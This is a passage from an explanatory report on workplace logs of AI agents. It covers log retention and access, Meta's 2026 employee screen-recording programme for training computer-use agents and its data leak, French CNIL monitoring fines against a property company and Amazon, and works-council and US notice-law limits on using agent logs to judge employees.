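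The six-month minimum for keeping log entries from 10 January ends on 10 July, when a rejected applicant may still have time to bring a claim. In Germany, for example, applicants normally have two months after a rejection to claim compensation for discrimination, and then three months to sue. The firm could therefore delete the CVs, the log and the salts on 1 September, six months after the rejections. If someone asks for erasure in March, the firm can refuse to erase entries that it must keep or needs to defend a claim. It should still delete anything else, such as details the agent has saved in its memory.

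The manager needs to read the log entries for this vacancy while she is filling it. A director who is not involved in the hiring can open the whole log if there is a complaint or a fault. Applicants can ask for their own entries but not other people's, and authorities can request what they need for an inquiry. The developer should receive error reports without the applicants' details.

The manager should not be able to change the log, because she may have to answer for the decisions it records. The firm can copy each entry to a server that she does not administer and send the final fingerprint to an outside witness. If the firm keeps a separate hash chain for each vacancy, it can delete this one in September without breaking the others. If an applicant has sued by then, the firm should keep that applicant's entries, and any others the court may need for comparison, until the case ends.

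## Recording employees' computers at Meta and in a French company

An employer can use an agent's log to judge the employee who works with the agent. Two cases of employers recording staff computers for other reasons suggest what could go wrong. Meta did so in 2026 to train computer-use agents, and a French property company did so to measure working time and productivity.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

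In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to a memo described in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026), Meta's models struggled with basic operations such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help by doing their normal work.

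The software covered more than 200 apps and websites, including Google Docs, LinkedIn and Gmail. When employees raised the inclusion of Gmail, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes this exchange and another in which Bosworth told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop.

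Meta said that it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only for training, not in performance reviews. Bosworth said the project had passed a privacy review. Employees still worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents, credit card details and information about Meta's users, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

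MCI would have made a poor audit log, because an investigator needs to know who did what and when, and Meta said that it "dissociated" the data from employees' identities and could not look up one person's records. But MCI recorded input events, typed text and pictures of the screen, much as a full agent log would.

MCI may also have collected more data than Meta had announced. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says an employee analysed MCI's log files with help from Anthropic's Claude. According to her post, Meta had attached MCI to its existing security software, which gave MCI access to the addresses of visited web pages, copied text, changes to code, and the times when a computer slept and woke. The post also said that MCI stored this data unencrypted. Other employees reproduced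 the analysis. A Meta spokesperson called its conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not answer questions about the details, and the post later disappeared.

### Messages from colleagues in Europe

Meta did not install the software in Europe, where privacy law is stricter. But it acknowledged in a document for staff that MCI would capture emails and chats between US employees and colleagues elsewhere. If an employee in Dublin told a colleague in California about a medical appointment, the message could enter the training data through the colleague's screen. Similarly, the aunt's email in the household example enters a log on a computer she has never used.

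Removing names from the records does not solve this, because a message often identifies its sender. It can also make it harder for the employee in Dublin to use her right under the GDPR to request a copy of her data or ask for it to be deleted. Meta had told staff that it could not find or delete one person's data.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, argued that employees had written their messages to do their jobs, and that feeding them to an AI model was incompatible with that purpose. Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that neither European employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". Even if that is true, the GDPR has no general exemption for personal data that a company collects as a by-product.

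The Irish regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). For *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, Carolan (2026) asked the European Commission whether existing law was sufficient, and the Commission pointed to the GDPR and the AI Act. Li Andersson, who chairs the European Parliament's employment committee, told Carolan that existing law was not sufficient, because privacy law protects individuals and Meta was pooling the work of its whole staff to train its systems. Her objection would apply even if Meta had removed every private detail from the data.

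### The leak inside Meta

In early June Meta loosened its policy, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). An employee can now pause the recording before opening a tax return, but this does little for the colleague in Dublin, who cannot tell whether the recording is on when a message arrives.

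On 18 June Meta discovered that databases of MCI data were open to anyone in the company. It closed them within four hours, but the fix failed, and Meta paused the programme on 22 June. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong, 2026) reports that an internal document listed full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, and "people & performance data" among the exposed records. Quartz (2026) adds tax and medical records, based on one employee's account. In the comment Ticong quotes, the employee says only that they had opened such records on a work computer, which does not establish that the records were exposed.

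The performance data is awkward for Meta because it had promised to keep MCI out of performance reviews. Meta may well have kept that promise, but a recorder that captures whatever is on the screen can capture an appraisal while a manager is writing it, and anyone with access to the database can then read it. Meta had tried to keep European staff out of the data by choosing which laptops to record, and to keep performance reviews separate by limiting how it used the data. Neither rule controlled which of other people's messages and documents appeared on a recorded screen.

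Bosworth later said that a researcher had put a processed form of the data in the wrong place, and that no outsider had broken in. According to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he also gave a technical reason for widening the opt-outs, which was that the programme was collecting too much similar data and models learn more from varied examples. If so, Meta could have trained its agents on much less data from the start, perhaps from volunteers.

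Meta said it had "no indication" that any employee had improperly accessed the data, much as OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records in the Medicare breach. How much Meta's statement shows depends on whether the company logged every time someone opened the databases, which its employees had no way to check.

MCI was still suspended two months after Meta halted it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap it. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but did not say whether it had already trained a model on the data.

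### The French screenshot decision

On 19 December 2024 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff. It published the decision without naming the company. The company had filmed employees in its office continuously, with sound, and had installed monitoring software on some of their computers. The software recorded inactivity whenever an employee did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a period that the company could set at 3 to 15 minutes. It also measured time spent on websites that the company considered unproductive, and took regular screenshots.

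If employees did not explain the inactive periods or make up the time, the company could deduct it from their pay. The CNIL objected that the software could not reliably measure working hours, because people also work away from the keyboard, for example in meetings or on the phone. It considered the screenshots especially intrusive because they could capture private emails, chats and passwords. The company had a legitimate interest in knowing whether its staff were working, but this did not justify the intrusion, so the monitoring had no legal basis. Botchorichvili writes in *France* that, in the CNIL's view, remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance.

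According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company said in its defence that it had told employees about the software orally and had used the measures for only 11 weeks. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) gives a longer period, from September 2021 to October 2022. The CNIL rejected the oral explanation because employees could not consult it later and nobody could check whether it had been complete.

Several people also shared one administrator account for the software, which the CNIL treated as a security failure. A record of who opened the screenshots would have shown only the administrator account, not which person had used it. The same problem arises when an agent uses a person's account. The company had also not assessed the risks to employees in advance, which the GDPR requires for this kind of monitoring. According to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), the CNIL considered the company's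 small size and turnover when setting the fine.

### Amazon's 31 days of scanner data

The CNIL had fined Amazon's French warehouse company far more, €32 million, on 27 December 2023. Workers carried scanners, and Amazon used the scans to measure the quality of each worker's work, their productivity and their inactivity. One indicator flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and another flagged ten minutes without a scan.

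Amazon could lawfully have used most of this data to run the warehouse on the day it was collected. The CNIL objected in particular to managers being able to see each worker's detailed indicators for the past 31 days. Amazon said it needed this history to help and assess workers, move them between tasks and plan the work. According to the law firm Freshfields, the CNIL replied that weekly statistics for each employee would have been enough. The CNIL also found the quality and inactivity indicators disproportionate, partly because Amazon already had many other real-time measurements.

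Amazon responded by switching off the scanning-speed indicator and raising the inactivity threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, according to BCLP's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Companies can appeal against the CNIL's decisions to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

An employer could not replace the entries in an agent's log with weekly statistics. If an agent paid a supplier twice, the employer could not tell why from the average number of payments that week. It would need the individual entries, possibly for months. The CNIL argued that Amazon's purposes did not require so much detail, so an employer that keeps detailed entries to investigate faults has a stronger case, provided it actually uses them for that. If managers regularly use the same entries to plan shifts and compare staff, the employer is doing something similar to what Amazon did.

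### When an agent's log measures the employee

Suppose two employees each check 100 of an agent's results a day. The first spends 4 seconds on each result, about 7 minutes in total, and changes 2 results. The second spends 45 seconds on each, or 75 minutes in total, and changes 12. A manager who sees only these figures might praise the first employee for speed and ask why the second keeps disagreeing with the agent. But if the agent made 12 mistakes in each set, the first employee missed at least 10.

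The log records when the agent asked for approval, when it received an answer and whether the person changed anything, because an investigator needs to know this. It wasn't designed to rank these two people. In the recruitment example, without the times, an investigator would lose the best evidence that nobody had really checked the rejections.

| Log entry | What it tells an investigator | What it could tell a supervisor |
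|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Whether the agent went beyond its instructions | How well the employee writes or understands the task |
| Time of approval | Whether approval came before the action | How fast the employee works |
| Correction | What the agent got wrong | How often the employee disagrees with the agent |
| Employee takes over the mouse | Who made the next click | How much help the employee needs |
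| Gap between tasks | Whether entries might be missing | When the employee was away |

Inactivity is an even worse measure of work for people who use agents than it was in the French case. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes while the employee reads a contract on paper, software with a three-minute limit would record the employee as inactive. If the agent instead moves the mouse in the employee's session, the software might count the agent's work as hers, even if she has gone home.

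Employees would also approve the agent's actions faster if they knew that slow approvals looked bad, and correct it less often if corrections counted against them. The employer's log would then look better, but employees would be supervising the agent less.

An employer can avoid much of this by recording only while the agent is working and, if the agent has its own session, only in that session. Managers can receive weekly figures for each type of task, such as how many of the agent's payments needed correction. The employer can keep exact times and employees' names in a part of the log that is opened only for a specific incident. In a team of two, even weekly figures would identify people, so the employer would have to combine figures from several teams or leave some out.

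### Why employers want the record

Employers have good reasons to keep the log. A company may have to explain a data leak to a regulator, a court or a customer, and the GDPR normally gives it 72 hours to report a serious data breach to the authorities. The log can also clear an employee of blame for something the agent did.

Employers may also need to discipline staff. A rule that the log is only about the agent should not protect an employee who was paid to approve a fraudulent payment. Looking up one approval because of a specific suspicion is very different from scoring every approval in case a suspicion arises.

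Employers may also want to train models on agents' logs. Bosworth described a future in which agents do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve". An agent's log already contains these directions, reviews and corrections, so a company with such a log would have much of the data Meta wanted without installing anything new. An employer that promises not to use the log in performance reviews should therefore also say whether it will train models on it.

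### Works councils and written limits

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An agent's log with names and approval times would almost certainly qualify. If the employer and the council cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. French employers with at least 50 staff must inform and consult the employees' elected committee before introducing monitoring, but do not need its consent.

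A useful agreement for an agent's log would list the log's fields, the purposes for which the employer may read them and the people who may do so. It could forbid rankings of employees and automatic alerts about slow approvals, and require a works council member to be present when someone searches the log by an employee's name. Each search should create an entry with the searcher's name, the date and the reason, which the works council could compare with the list of incidents. If managers opened the log 200 times in a month with only 3 incidents, the council could ask why.

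An agreement with a works council cannot make an excessive log lawful, and it might not keep a log out of court. On the same day as the French decision, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in K GmbH, a German case about personnel software, that such agreements must comply with the GDPR and that courts can fully review whether the processing is necessary. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer and a works council had no power to bar judges from considering video evidence of deliberate misconduct. An employer could still dismiss an employee on the basis of a log that the agreement reserved for investigating faults in the agent.

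Once its postponed rules take effect, the AI Act will also require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. In December 2025 the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 for proposals that go further. They would restrict automated decisions about hiring and firing and give workers a say in how employers use such systems. The Commission told Carolan it was considering a "Quality Jobs Act" for the end of 2026 that might cover the subject.

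### Notice laws in the United States

US law mostly requires employers to disclose monitoring and lets them decide how much to do. In New York, a private employer that monitors email, telephone or internet use must tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post a notice at work. Fines rise from $500 for a first violation to $3,000 for the third. Connecticut also requires written notice and sets the same fines. In Delaware, employers must either give notice each day an employee uses the company's email or internet, or give notice once and have the employee acknowledge it.

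An employer could meet these rules with one paragraph in the documents a new employee signs, and then use an agent's log to rank its staff. California's privacy law is broader. Since 2023 it has given employees of larger companies the right to know what personal information their employer collects and why, and to ask for a copy or its deletion, with exceptions. It also restricts uses that employees would not reasonably expect, so an employer there would find it harder to use a log kept for investigating agents to judge employees' performance.

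The notice laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware protect only employees. Meta told its non-US staff that their messages to American colleagues might be recorded, but none of these laws would have required it to give the same warning to a customer who wrote to those colleagues.
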